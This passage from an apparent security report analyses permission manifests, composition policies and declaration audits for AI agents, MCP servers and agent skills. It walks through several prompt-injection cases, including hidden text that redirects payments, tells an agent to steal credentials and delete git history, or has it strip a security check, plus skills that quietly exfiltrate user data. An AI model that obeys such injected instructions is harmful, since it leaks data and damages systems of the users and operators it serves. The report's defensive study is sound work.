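| Earlier call | Later call: read the private repository | Later call: fetch a documentation page | Later call: comment on the public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private repository | allow | audit | deny |
| Fetch a documentation page | allow | allow | audit |
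| Comment on the public repository | allow | allow | allow |

The order matters because an agent that hasn't yet read the private code can't put it in a comment. Fetching a page after reading the code could also leak some of it, but the agent often has to look things up at that point, so the operator logs those calls instead of blocking them. The "deny" entry has a drawback too. If the agent finds a bug in the library while upgrading the project, it can't report the bug in that session, even in a comment that contains no private code.

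*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with a tool that reads database records and a GitHub client that updates a project. Its vetting stage rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and sends data outside. Neither tool does both, so both pass. The system denies the GitHub update only at run time, when the request follows the database read. This check catches a kind of leak that *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes as difficult to detect because each operation looks legitimate and only the flow of data reveals the theft.

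The number of rules grows quickly when they cover combinations of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses a catalog of 32 tools, 22 of them modeled on a production coding agent. The 32 tools form 992 ordered pairs and 4,960 groups of three. The study assigns each tool to one of 16 security policies and combines policies rather than tools, which leaves 240 ordered pairs of different policies. Most pairs of tools include another publisher's tool, so publishers couldn't write these rules in any case, and the rules belong with the operator or the host.

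Rules on pairs of tools are also crude. They don't track the data, so reading a license file blocks the same later calls as reading a password. Tracking the data would be more precise, but Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a language model mixes its inputs in ways that make detailed tracking intractable. Their rules apply only within a single run, so an agent could save private text to a file in one run and publish it in the next. If the agent has a shell, it can read and send with the same tool, so the only relevant rule is whether one shell command may follow another.

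They have not implemented or tested the framework, and one of its formal properties is weaker than they suggest. It requires an agent's effective permissions to satisfy

$$\mathit{eff} \subseteq \mathit{cap} \cap \bigcup_t \mathit{perm}(t),$$

where $\mathit{cap}$ is what the agent holds and $\mathit{perm}(t)$ is what each active tool declares. The paper lists chains like the file-and-email one among the attacks this prevents. But an agent that holds both permissions and uses both tools stays inside the union, so the theft satisfies the condition. Only the composition policy rules it out.

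### Proper access, wrong purpose

Some misuse involves no suspicious combination of permissions. For example, the manifest of an agent that pays a company's invoices has to include the payment service, and a payment to a thief uses the same host, method and path as a payment to a supplier. AgentBound failed to stop one such attack, in which hidden text redirected cryptocurrency transfers.

More detailed rules would help. An operator could restrict the recipient to a list of approved suppliers and cap the amount, which applies least privilege to a call's arguments. The publisher can't write that list because it doesn't know the company's suppliers. Even with the list, the agent could pay a real supplier twice or pay an inflated invoice. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call can also be permitted after the evidence for it has gone stale. For example, a supplier might have withdrawn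 the invoice since the agent read it.

The same thing can happen with the library upgrader. A hidden instruction on the documentation site could cause it to remove a security check from the project's code and include the change in its pull request. The agent would read the repository, push a branch and open a pull request, exactly as its task requires. Here $U \subseteq N$ and $R = N$, so least privilege holds even though the agent does harm. The sets contain only pairs of an operation and a resource, which don't include the content of the change.

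*Clawed and Dangerous* opens with an attack that a manifest might only partly prevent. A developer asks an agent to summarize GitHub issues and update a project's documentation. Text hidden in one issue tells the agent to steal the developer's cloud credentials and delete the `.git` directory, which holds the project's history. A manifest that limits the agent to the project folder would protect the credentials, which are stored elsewhere, but it might well not protect the history, because git has to write to `.git` whenever the agent commits a change.

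Adding more detail to the manifest doesn't close this gap. A list precise enough to allow only the right payment would have to include the recipient, the amount and the invoice, so someone would already have decided what the agent should do. For actions like payments and merges, each one needs review by a person or a separate check, as already happens when maintainers review the upgrader's pull request.

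### Whether an agent's needs can be fixed in advance

A more general objection to manifests is that nobody can know beforehand what an agent will need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li et al., 2025) contrasts MCP servers with phone apps, whose uses are well defined. A server connects an agent to general resources and does whatever the agent asks, so the paper suggests granting access at the moment of use instead of relying on "broad upfront declarations." *Clawed and Dangerous* goes further and argues that nobody can fully specify either an agent's access or its acceptable behavior before deployment.

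Li and colleagues support their argument with a scan of 2,562 MCP servers' source code. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and low-level memory functions in 25 (1%). But they didn't run the servers, so the study doesn't measure how a server's needs change from one request to the next. If anything, the scan supports manifests, because it found no file functions in about three-quarters of the servers, and their publishers could presumably have declared that they need no files. That share is probably too high, since the scan skipped third-party packages, which may open files for a server.

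The paper also concludes that less popular servers are the more aggressive ones, because servers with at most 10 GitHub stars accounted for 1,837 "API calls." That seems to be a misreading. The figures for all the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, so they must count servers, and most servers simply have few stars. Dividing by the number of servers in each range reverses the pattern for system and file functions:

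| GitHub stars | Servers | With network functions | With system functions | With file functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| More than 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular servers are probably larger and do more, so they would need the broadest manifests, and short ones would suit them poorly.

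The usual reply to the objection is that a manifest doesn't have to predict each task. It sets a cap, and the host narrows the access for each task. If task $k$ needs access $N_k$, the publisher has to declare enough for all supported tasks, so

$$\bigcup_k N_k \subseteq D.$$

A manifest can therefore be exactly right for the agent and too broad for every single task. The host then makes an estimate $\hat{N}_k$ of what the current task needs and grants at most

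$$G_k = D \cap L \cap \hat{N}_k.$$

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies. An agent's role sets the ceiling, a classifier narrows it to the current task, and a further layer blocks dangerous combinations of permissions, even if each one is legitimate on its own. The project built a set of 600 synthetic workplace tasks, each labeled with the fewest of 15 permissions it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by role because nobody could reissue a human employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions it needs when someone assigns the task. Even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential that the host never supplies.

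That last point holds only if the estimate is good. If $\hat{N}_k$ is too narrow, the task fails, and if it is too broad, the agent keeps access it doesn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which frontier models omitted permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making the model more cautious wouldn't fix both mistakes. An attacker may also influence the estimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could ask for broader access than the user intended. The cap $D$ helps here because no prompt can push the grant beyond it.

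Asking the user to narrow an agent's permissions also has a weakness. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Many of those requests were surely fine, but a user who approves nearly every request won't narrow the agent's permissions much.

A manifest that limits an agent to the permissions its tasks could require works well for agents with a definite job. An agent that upgrades software libraries will never need email or a camera, whatever the project, so its manifest can rule them out permanently. It may still need something its publisher didn't foresee, such as release notes on a second website, and a strict limit would block that until the publisher updates the manifest. A general assistant that handles email, code and shopping needs almost every permission for one task or another, so the limit does little. Nearly all the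 protection then has to come from narrowing the permissions for each task.

### Permissions in two Internet-Drafts

Two proposals from 2026 describe whole agents in a machine-readable file. *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) includes detailed permissions, while *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) mostly describes what an agent offers its users. Both are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

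The IETF has endorsed neither ADL nor ACPM. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, anyone can write a draft, the opinions in it are the author's alone, and it has no formal status. Nederveld submitted ADL as an individual, aiming for a standard. Its March 2026 revision expired on September 19, apparently without a successor. ACPM dates from June 25 and expires on December 27, and its intended status is only "Informational".

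In ADL, the library upgrader's permissions could be:

```json
{ "permissions": {
    "network": {
      "allowed_hosts": ["docs.library.example", "github.com", "api.github.com"],
      "allowed_protocols": ["https"] },
    "filesystem": {
      "allowed_paths": [{ "path": "/workspace/**", "access": "read_write" }] },
    "execution": { "allowed_commands": ["git"], "allow_shell": false } } }
```

ACPM's closest equivalent is much shorter:

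```json
{ "trust": { "sandbox": {
    "isolation": "container",
    "network_egress": "allowlist" } } }
```

The ACPM file reveals that the agent can contact only approved hosts, but has no field for naming them. The two compare as follows:

| | ADL | ACPM |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Hosts, ports and protocols | None, allowlist or full |
| Files | Paths, each with read, write or both | No field |
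| Commands | Allowed and denied commands, and a shell switch | No field |
| Missing permissions | The runtime must deny the access | No effect on access |
| Enforcement | The runtime must enforce the permissions | None; readers must verify the claims themselves |
| Rules on which tool may follow which | None | None |

ADL's permissions are close to requests, except that the draft doesn't include a general step in which the user approves each entry. Under the draft, the runtime allows what the file grants and denies the rest. Unless a runtime adds an approval step, the agent gets all the access it declares, as on Android before 2015. A runtime that can't enforce some type of permission must warn the user and should refuse to run the agent.

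ADL can name a host but nothing more specific, so it can't separate the chosen repository from the user's others. It also has trouble limiting general powers. The draft's sample file sets `allow_shell` to false but allows the `python3` command, and a Python program can start a shell unless the runtime also controls the programs that Python launches. Every ADL file must classify the sensitivity of the agent's data, from public to restricted, which supplies one of the labels that the trifecta requires. But ADL has no rule that stops restricted data from going to an outside host.

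ACPM uses "capability" for features such as MCP support. Van Bussel describes its entries as "claims, not contracts", or hints in this report's terms. Its delegation rules are a little stronger, since they can allow, deny or require approval when one agent hands work to another, and software that follows the draft must not treat "require approval" as "allow". These rules could stop the upgrader from passing a job to an agent with unrestricted network access, but they don't limit what the upgrader itself does.

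## Declaring too much and declaring too little

Even when the manifest vocabulary has the right entries, publishers list access that the software doesn't need or leave out access that it has. Researchers have counted both errors in phone apps, browser extensions and agent skills, but their definitions differ, so many of their percentages can't be compared.

### Precision and recall

With declared access $D$, needed access $N$ and reachable access $R$, the two errors are

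$$\text{over-declaration} = D \setminus N, \qquad \text{under-declaration} = R \setminus D.$$

Each has a matching score. Precision is the share of declared access that the task needs, and recall is the share of reachable access that the manifest declares:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap N|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Precision and recall are usually measured against the same set of correct answers. For a manifest, precision is measured against what the agent needs and recall against what it can do, because a reader wants to know whether the agent needs what it asks for and whether it can do anything the manifest leaves out.

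Suppose the library upgrader runs as a skill with no sandbox, and a reviewer looks at six capabilities:

| Capability | Declared | Needed | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chosen repository | yes | yes | yes |
| Push a branch | yes | yes | yes |
| Fetch documentation pages | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the clipboard | yes | no | yes |
| Use the user's GitHub token | no | yes | yes |
| Run shell commands | no | no | yes |

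Three of the four declared capabilities are needed, so precision is 75%. Four of the six reachable capabilities are declared, so recall is 67%. The clipboard is over-declared, while the token and the shell are under-declared. Neither score counts correct omissions, such as the camera and Bluetooth. Counting them inflated AgentBound's 96.5% accuracy.

If a host started enforcing this manifest, the agent would lose the shell and the token. It could still do its job without the shell, but it couldn't push a branch without the token. The publisher would probably add the token but leave the harmless-looking clipboard line, which would give 80% precision and 100% recall. The publisher could also have reached 100% recall without any enforcement by declaring all six capabilities, but precision would have fallen to 67%.

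### Finding out what a task needs

Needed access is the hardest of these sets to measure. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it by removing permissions. Its system tests rule files, such as AGENTS.md, which give a coding agent instructions for a particular repository. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The system runs the agent on a task with all of them, then repeats the run from the same starting point with one removed. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task didn't need that permission.

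In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and contact the server. The system therefore makes one full run and three restricted ones. The tests must be independent of the rule file, because its author could otherwise make the upload a condition for passing.

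The method flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. But one task may need a permission that another doesn't, so a publisher would have to repeat the test for every kind of task the agent supports.

A task may also have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 3.2% of Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services and their data. The alternatives always allow different operations. $D \setminus N$ then depends on which alternative the researcher picks as $N$. Testing for unnecessary permissions by removing one at a time can also mislead. If either of two permissions is enough and the manifest lists both, each will look unnecessary, but removing both would break the task.

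Researchers who study thousands of programs can't run every task, so they mostly analyze the code instead. Let $B$ be the access that the code appears to use. They count $D \setminus B$ as over-declaration and $B \setminus D$ as under-declaration. Even a perfect analysis of the code would miss some over-declaration, because code can use access that no task needs.

### Stowaway and Android apps

In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to measure over-declaration in Android apps. They first had to find out which permission each system function requires, because Google's documentation listed permissions for only 78 functions and was wrong about six of them. The team modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then used automatically generated tests to call as many functions as they could. They covered 85% of the system's functions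 and found 1,259 that check a permission.

Stowaway disassembles an app, lists the protected functions it calls, and works out the largest set of permissions the app could need. Any other permission in the manifest counts as unnecessary. The team downloaded 964 apps in October 2010, set 24 aside for developing the tool, checked 40 by hand, and ran Stowaway automatically on the other 900.

Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps (35.8%) for having unnecessary permissions. Some apps choose which functions to call only while running, which makes their code hard to analyze. Among the 795 apps without unresolved calls of this kind, Stowaway flagged 32.7%. Of the flagged apps in this group, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had at most four.

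In the sample checked by hand, Stowaway flagged 42 permissions as unnecessary, but 3 of them were needed. Felt and colleagues used this 7% error rate to lower their estimate of the share of apps that requested permissions they didn't use, from 32.7% to 30.4%. However, the 7% is an error rate for permissions, and the estimate counts apps. Only 1 of the 18 flagged apps in the sample had no unnecessary permissions, which would give an estimate of about 30.9%.

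The team attributed much of this to confusion. Developers asked for permissions whose names sounded relevant, copied bad advice from message boards, or forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing. Many didn't realize that their app needed no permission for a task it left to another app. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture.

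Some developers may have had a better reason. At the time, Android didn't automatically update an app if the new version requested more permissions. A developer who expected to need the microphone next year could avoid this problem by requesting it now.

Stowaway didn't measure under-declaration, which Android's enforcement mostly rules out.

### Chrome extensions

Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, similarly studied Chrome extensions for both errors. They downloaded 136,018 extensions from Google's Web Store in December 2019. To learn which permission allows which function, they generated test extensions with different permissions and recorded which calls worked. They then searched each real extension's code for those calls.

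An extension counted as over-privileged if its manifest listed at least one permission that its code didn't appear to use. This was true of 80,470 extensions (59.2%). Some of the unused permissions are powerful. For example, 18,991 extensions requested access to cookies, and 12,174 of them had no code that used it.

The study can overcount or undercount extensions that request too much. Its tools miss code that an extension hides, downloads or generates while running, so some of the 80,470 extensions may use every permission they list. An extension that lists only website addresses automatically counts as compliant, even if it asks to read every site on the web. The 59.2% figure therefore doesn't cover excessive access to websites, which is probably what users should worry about most.

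The team also found 13,217 extensions (9.7%) whose code called a protected function without the matching permission. Chrome blocks most such calls, but scripts that an extension inserts into a web page can use permissions the user has given that page. If a user lets a map site read their location, an extension running on that site can read it too. About 21% of the extensions with undeclared calls tried to get the user's location. Others called an outdated function for opening tabs. The researchers think developers forgot to remove these calls when they converted older apps.

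The same extensions often had both errors. Of the 13,217 with undeclared calls, 11,563 (87%) also listed permissions they didn't use, compared with 56% of the rest. Larger extensions have more room for either mistake, but carelessness would also produce this pattern, since a publisher who never updates the manifest will end up with both extra and missing entries.

### What 6,309 skills declared

In October 2026, Pandey, Singh and colleagues reported the opposite balance for agent skills in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They scanned 6,309 listings on two marketplaces, SkillsMP and ClawHub, between July 28 and August 25. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. The team compared these inferred capabilities with the skill's `allowed-tools` field, which pre-approves tools but doesn't restrict anything.

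Most skills had nothing to compare. Of the 6,061 with readable headers, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. The comparison for those 770 covered five classes of capability, including shell commands, reading files and network access. It left out credentials and environment variables because the field has no way to express them. The results were:

| Declaration compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of 770 |
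|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | 22% |
| Only understates | 300 | 39% |
| Only overstates | 147 | 19% |
| Understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |

457 declarations (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. Publishers mostly left out shell and network access, and mostly overstated file reading.

These errors are measured against the skill's own files ($B \setminus D$). Under the stricter definition, $R \setminus D$, nearly all of the 770 skills would under-declare, because a skill can normally direct an agent to use anything in the session, even if the skill's field doesn't list it.

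On ClawHub, 88% of the 388 skills that declared something understated their access, compared with 31% of 382 on SkillsMP. These rounded percentages and the total of 457 understated skills imply 340 on ClawHub and 117 on SkillsMP. At least 99 SkillsMP declarations must then have only overstated access, and some of the 117 may have overstated it too. Understatement is therefore clearly the main error on ClawHub, but it may not be on SkillsMP.

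Skills can also get access through other people's software. The study found that of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency, such as a software package, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version. An update to one of these dependencies could give a skill new abilities without changing the skill's own files. In 75 skills, a dependency pointed to a host that someone else might be able to take over. The scan checked that dependencies existed, but not that they were the ones the publisher intended.

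### How far to trust the 59%

The whole comparison depends on the model's list of capabilities, and nobody has published a check of those lists. People read 140 apparently harmless skills in full, but they were looking for missed threats. Repeated scans agreed 84% of the time, but only about whether a skill was malicious or suspicious. If the model assumed too readily that skills use the shell, many accurate declarations would look understated.

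Actual runs give only weak support. The team ran almost every skill once in a sandbox and recorded shell use in 518 of them, about 8%, whereas the model had inferred shell access for half. One run exercises only part of a skill, so the gap doesn't prove the model wrong. Of the skills with declarations, 91 used at least one of the comparable capabilities in their run, and 54 of those used one they hadn't declared. But most runs had no control run without the skill, and in the few that had one, the agent used the shell both with and without the skill. Some of the 54 mismatches may therefore come from the agent's default behavior rather than the skill.

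Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the rubric and prompts are proprietary and the scan reports are private. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built the scanner. Pandey and colleagues disclose this and say that no third party has evaluated it.

The sample was also uneven. The team chose skills from bands of popularity, measured by stars on SkillsMP and downloads on ClawHub, and left out the most popular skills and those nobody used. One publisher supplied 266 listings, and if a publisher copies the same header into every skill, one mistake can be counted many times.

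The finding that few skills declare anything is much more reliable, because a program can establish it just by reading the header. The 59% figure is a reasonable first estimate for these 770 skills, but it would be a mistake to apply it to skills in general.

### Does enforcement explain the difference?

Pandey and colleagues call the cause of this reversal mechanical. Phones and browsers enforce their permissions, so an app can request more than it needs but can't use what it didn't request. Nothing enforces a skill's field, so the skill can do far more than the field lists.

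The first half of this is right. The worked example and the thousands of Chrome extensions that contain undeclared calls both follow this pattern. The browser blocks most of those calls.

The second half is less convincing. Without enforcement, publishers face no penalty for omissions, but they face none for extra entries either. That explains why understatement can persist, but not why it should be more common than overstatement. Models also don't consistently err in one direction. AgentBound's generated manifests mostly left things out, but *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test in which models tended to give subagents too much access to the workspace, and another in which coding agents often made both mistakes.

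Enforcement also can't explain why ClawHub's rate is nearly three times SkillsMP's, because neither marketplace's skills have an enforced field.

A simpler explanation is that publishers never meant a pre-approval field to be a full list. If the library upgrader's publisher lists file reading but leaves out the shell, the user gets a prompt before each shell command, which may be what the publisher wants. Under the study's method, this declaration would still count as understated. Cautious publishers would tend to pre-approve harmless tools and leave out risky ones, which fits the finding that publishers overstate file reading and omit the shell and network. The data also fit the explanation Pandey and colleagues suggest, that publishers find it easier to name concrete things like files than diffuse ones like a network connection.

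ClawHub publishers also have other places to declare access. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, the documentation for the agent that ClawHub serves, a publisher can list the environment variables, command-line programs and configuration files that a skill needs. The upgrader's header could include:

```yaml
metadata:
  openclaw:
    requires:
      env: [GITHUB_TOKEN]
      bins: [git, curl]
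```

A reader can tell from this that the skill probably runs commands and contacts the internet, since `curl` fetches web pages. The October study compared only the `allowed-tools` field, so it would count the skill as understated if that field omitted the shell.

ClawHub also gives publishers a reason to fill in these other fields, because its security analysis flags mismatches. In March 2026, for example, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated the skill Skill Build Helper "suspicious", partly because its instructions let the agent read environment variables that the skill hadn't declared. This can't fully explain the 88%, though. The study excluded environment variables, so only the list of programs overlaps much with what it compared.

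The two marketplaces also carry different skills. The study found a notable risk in 65.6% of ClawHub's listings and 39.0% of SkillsMP's. A skill that uses files, a shell and the network can fail the comparison by omitting any of them, while one that only gives writing advice needs no access and so can't understate it. The study doesn't compare skills with the same number of capabilities on both marketplaces, which would be necessary to separate this effect from carelessness.

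The best test would give the same publishers a field that clearly asks for a complete list, then enforce it for only some of them. If enforcement is the cause, the enforced group should have fewer omissions and more unnecessary entries. Until someone tries this, the fair conclusion is that enforcement stops publishers from getting away with omissions. It is still unclear why so many skill declarations are incomplete, but my guess is that the purpose of the field matters more than the lack of enforcement.

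### Skills that do more than the user asked

*SkillScope* measures excess privilege without using a declaration. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorize it or if the task succeeds without it. An action can therefore be over-privileged even if the publisher declared it.

One of its examples is a skill that tracks periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer, network settings and command history.

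The system looks for suspicious actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, then generates user requests that should trigger them. It runs each request twice, once normally and once without the suspicious action, and a language model judges whether the action was authorized and whether the task still succeeded without it. Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 had at least one suspicious action, and the system confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 (9.6% of all skills). In 5,541 of these, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, which a scanner that reads only scripts would miss.

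A manual check of 300 confirmed skills found about 94% of the results valid after weighting. That check doesn't show how many over-privileged skills were missed, but on a separate set of 200 labeled skills, the system found 95 of the 100 that had a problem.

The study also reports excess in 7,033 of 16,743 generated requests, or 42%. The system generated these requests specifically to reach suspicious actions, so 42% isn't the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong.

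### Descriptions that don't match the code

MCP tools come with a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when to call them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared these descriptions with the tools' code. In its opening example, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

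The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. A language model compared each tool's description with its code twice, checking once for consistency and once for inconsistency. A third query settled any disagreement. The system found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 it could compare. At least one mismatch appeared on 35% of the servers.

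The true rate is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the system had called inconsistent and 200 that it had called consistent, and found 8 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. They report a recall of 97% from this balanced sample, but consistent tools are far more common in the full collection. If 5 in every 200 tools that the system called consistent are actually inconsistent, it missed nearly 400 mismatches. That would raise the rate to about 13% and lower the recall to about 83%, although five mistakes are too few for a precise estimate.

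Most mismatches had little to do with undeclared access. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description listed a capability the code lacked, such as searching cloud storage when the tool searched only local files. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files, sending data out or using excessive resources, made up 24.8% of mismatches, or about 2.8% of the tools compared. This isn't a complete count of under-declaration, because some tools also had undeclared functions, which can involve extra access.

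Suppose the library upgrader sends a usage report to its publisher. The code sends the report, the declaration covers the access, the description doesn't mention it, and the user's task doesn't need it. The five studies' definitions would treat it differently:

| Study | What counts as an error | Share with an error | Would the usage report count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | An app requests a permission its code doesn't use | 35.8% of 900 apps | No |
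| Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues | An extension requests a permission its code doesn't use | 59.2% of 136,018 extensions | No |
| Pandey and colleagues | A skill's files show a capability its tool list omits | 59% of 770 declaring skills | No |
| *SkillScope* | A skill takes an action the request didn't authorize or need | 9.6% of 68,312 skills | Yes |
| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | A tool's description doesn't match its code | 11.2% of 17,030 tools | Yes |

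The two 59% figures measure opposite errors, so their agreement is a coincidence. Only the figures for Android apps and Chrome extensions are close to comparable, but the extension study also counted optional permissions, which an extension may list for a feature the user never turns on.

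## Who checks a manifest, and what each check shows

A reader can't tell from a manifest alone whether its publisher listed the right access. Somebody has to check the list, and a label such as "verified" can refer to very different checks.

### Four claims about a manifest

A check can support any of four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | In terms of the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A particular publisher issued the manifest | None |
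| Form | The file follows the rules of its format | None |
| Containment | The software can't go beyond the manifest | $R \subseteq D$ |
| Need | The task needs everything in the manifest | $D \subseteq N$ |

Under-declaration breaks containment, and over-declaration breaks need. A manifest can fail on both and still have a valid signature. Suppose the library upgrader's publisher signs this one:

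```json
{ "agent": "library-upgrader", "version": "1.1",
  "repositories": "one, chosen by the user",
  "contents": "read and write",
  "pull_requests": "read and write",
  "network_hosts": ["docs.library.example"],
  "clipboard": "read" }
```

The software never uses the clipboard, but it does send a copy of the repository to `stats.publisher.example`, which the manifest leaves out.

The publisher signs the file by computing a short code from its exact contents and combining that code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature on the false manifest passes this test. It would also pass if the publisher had signed a file with a missing bracket, so a valid signature doesn't show that the manifest is true or well formed.

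The customer learns only who made the false statement, but can then complain to that publisher or block its other software. If a signature covers the software too, as it can on a Docker Kit, it also shows that the manifest and the software belong together.

### What each method can establish

After signing, schema validation is the easiest check to run. A schema lists the fields a manifest may contain and the type of value each one takes, and a program can compare a file with it almost instantly. This check would catch a number where a host name belongs, but not a misspelled host name. The MCP registry has a schema for its entries, yet a contributor to *Improving the quality of server entries published to the Official MCP Registry* found that only about a third of the entries with configuration settings produced a valid configuration.

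A correctly formatted line may also have no effect. In version 2 of the Kit format, Docker marks four kinds of network pattern, including ranges of ports and of IP addresses, as "Parsed; enforcement pending". A rule meant to block a range of addresses could therefore pass the format check and presumably block nothing.

Static analysis examines code without running it, as the Android and Chrome studies did. It could find `stats.publisher.example` in the upgrader's code, though probably not if the program assembled the address from pieces or downloaded it later. It also requires access to the code, which the publisher of a remote MCP server can keep private. Cost is less of a problem, since AgentBound's generator drafted manifests from code for about $0.34 per server.

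In a test run, the tester gives the upgrader a sample repository and records every file it opens and every host it contacts. A single request to `stats.publisher.example` proves that the manifest is false. A clean run proves much less. If the upgrader makes undeclared requests in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ independent test runs all look clean is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if customers start the agent 100,000 times a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean 500 runs a day with undeclared requests.

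Even that calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. A dishonest publisher can write software that behaves well when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. One of the attacks in AgentBound's evaluation changed a tool's description only after a few calls, so a tester who called the tool once would have missed it. An honest publisher's agent may also do something new when it reads a web page that no tester tried.

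Test runs can also show that a task needs a particular permission. *Aletheia* tests for this by removing one permission at a time. But a permission that one task doesn't need may still be necessary for another.

A sandbox that enforces the manifest contains the agent without anyone having to find the undeclared request first. It blocks `stats.publisher.example` on every run. But it can't show whether the agent needs the access it declares. The sandbox would leave the unused clipboard permission in place, and it would allow the repository to be sent to that address if the publisher declared the address and the customer approved it.

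The sandbox may not work as described, either. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. The sandbox's stated limits therefore have to be tested. For the upgrader, an operator could run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a host not listed in the manifest.

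### Who does the checking

| Checker | Usual methods | Cost | Incentive | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Signing, reading its own code, test runs | Low, because it knows the software | Wants quick approval and few complaints | Its own lies, and packages written by others |
| Registry or store | Identity checks, schema validation, automatic scans, some test runs | Low per listing but high across thousands | Wants a large catalog and no scandals | Code on the publisher's server |
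| Independent auditor | Static analysis, test runs, access to staff and documents | High for a detailed audit | Depends on who pays | Anything outside the agreed scope or version |
| Customer's runtime | Enforcement and logs | Set-up time and broken tasks | Customer suffers the loss if a check fails | What an approved service does with the data |
| Regulator | Demands for records, test runs, penalties | High, and limited by staff | Has a public duty but many other priorities | Most products, until someone complains |

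An honest publisher can do the most thorough check for the least money. A skill on skills.sh for preparing submissions to OpenAI's directory has an agent read the code behind every tool and compare it with the tool's annotations. If they don't match, the agent asks the developer before changing anything. This check would catch a forgotten clipboard line, but a publisher who added the secret upload on purpose would ignore the result.

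Auditors can work for the publisher, the customer or themselves. An auditor paid by the publisher has a reason to be lenient, while one who sells warnings has a reason to find problems. PolicyLayer, a vendor with its own MCP registry, says it has classified and graded 32,000 servers and continuously rescans them. Checks on that scale have to be mostly automatic, so they share the limits of automatic scans.

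The customer's runtime is the best check on containment for software on the customer's own machine, but it helps less with a remote server. If the user sends the repository to the publisher's server for analysis, the runtime can record that transfer but can't determine whether the server then forwards a copy. A regulator with the power to demand the server's logs could find out, though probably long afterwards.

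None of the five has a strong reason to check whether the agent needs every permission in its manifest. The publisher loses nothing by listing an extra one, and an auditor will attract more attention by reporting a secret upload than by reporting an unused clipboard permission. The customer would gain the most from a shorter manifest but usually knows the least about the software.

### Audits of privacy labels

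App stores offer the best evidence of what happens when publishers describe their own software and nothing enforces the description. Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020, and Google has required a similar Data safety section since July 2022. Developers state what data their app collects and why, and the store displays the answers. Android enforces an app's declared permissions, but the app's Data safety section works only as a hint.

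In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues tested 1,687 apps from Apple's German App Store. They put 18 recognizable pieces of data on the test phones, opened each app without interacting with it, and searched its network traffic for that data and for contact with known trackers. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true figure is probably higher, because many apps collect most of their data only after someone signs in or starts using them.

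*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) used an automated program to operate almost 5,000 Android apps and compared the results with the apps' Data safety sections. It found that 81% misrepresented the data they collected or shared. Third-party libraries were the most common source, but the researchers traced discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases. They also blamed gaps and ambiguities in Google's instructions, so some developers may have thought their answers were correct.

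The studies covered different stores and years, and only the Android study involved operating the apps, so the gap between 16% and 81% doesn't show that Apple's developers are more honest.

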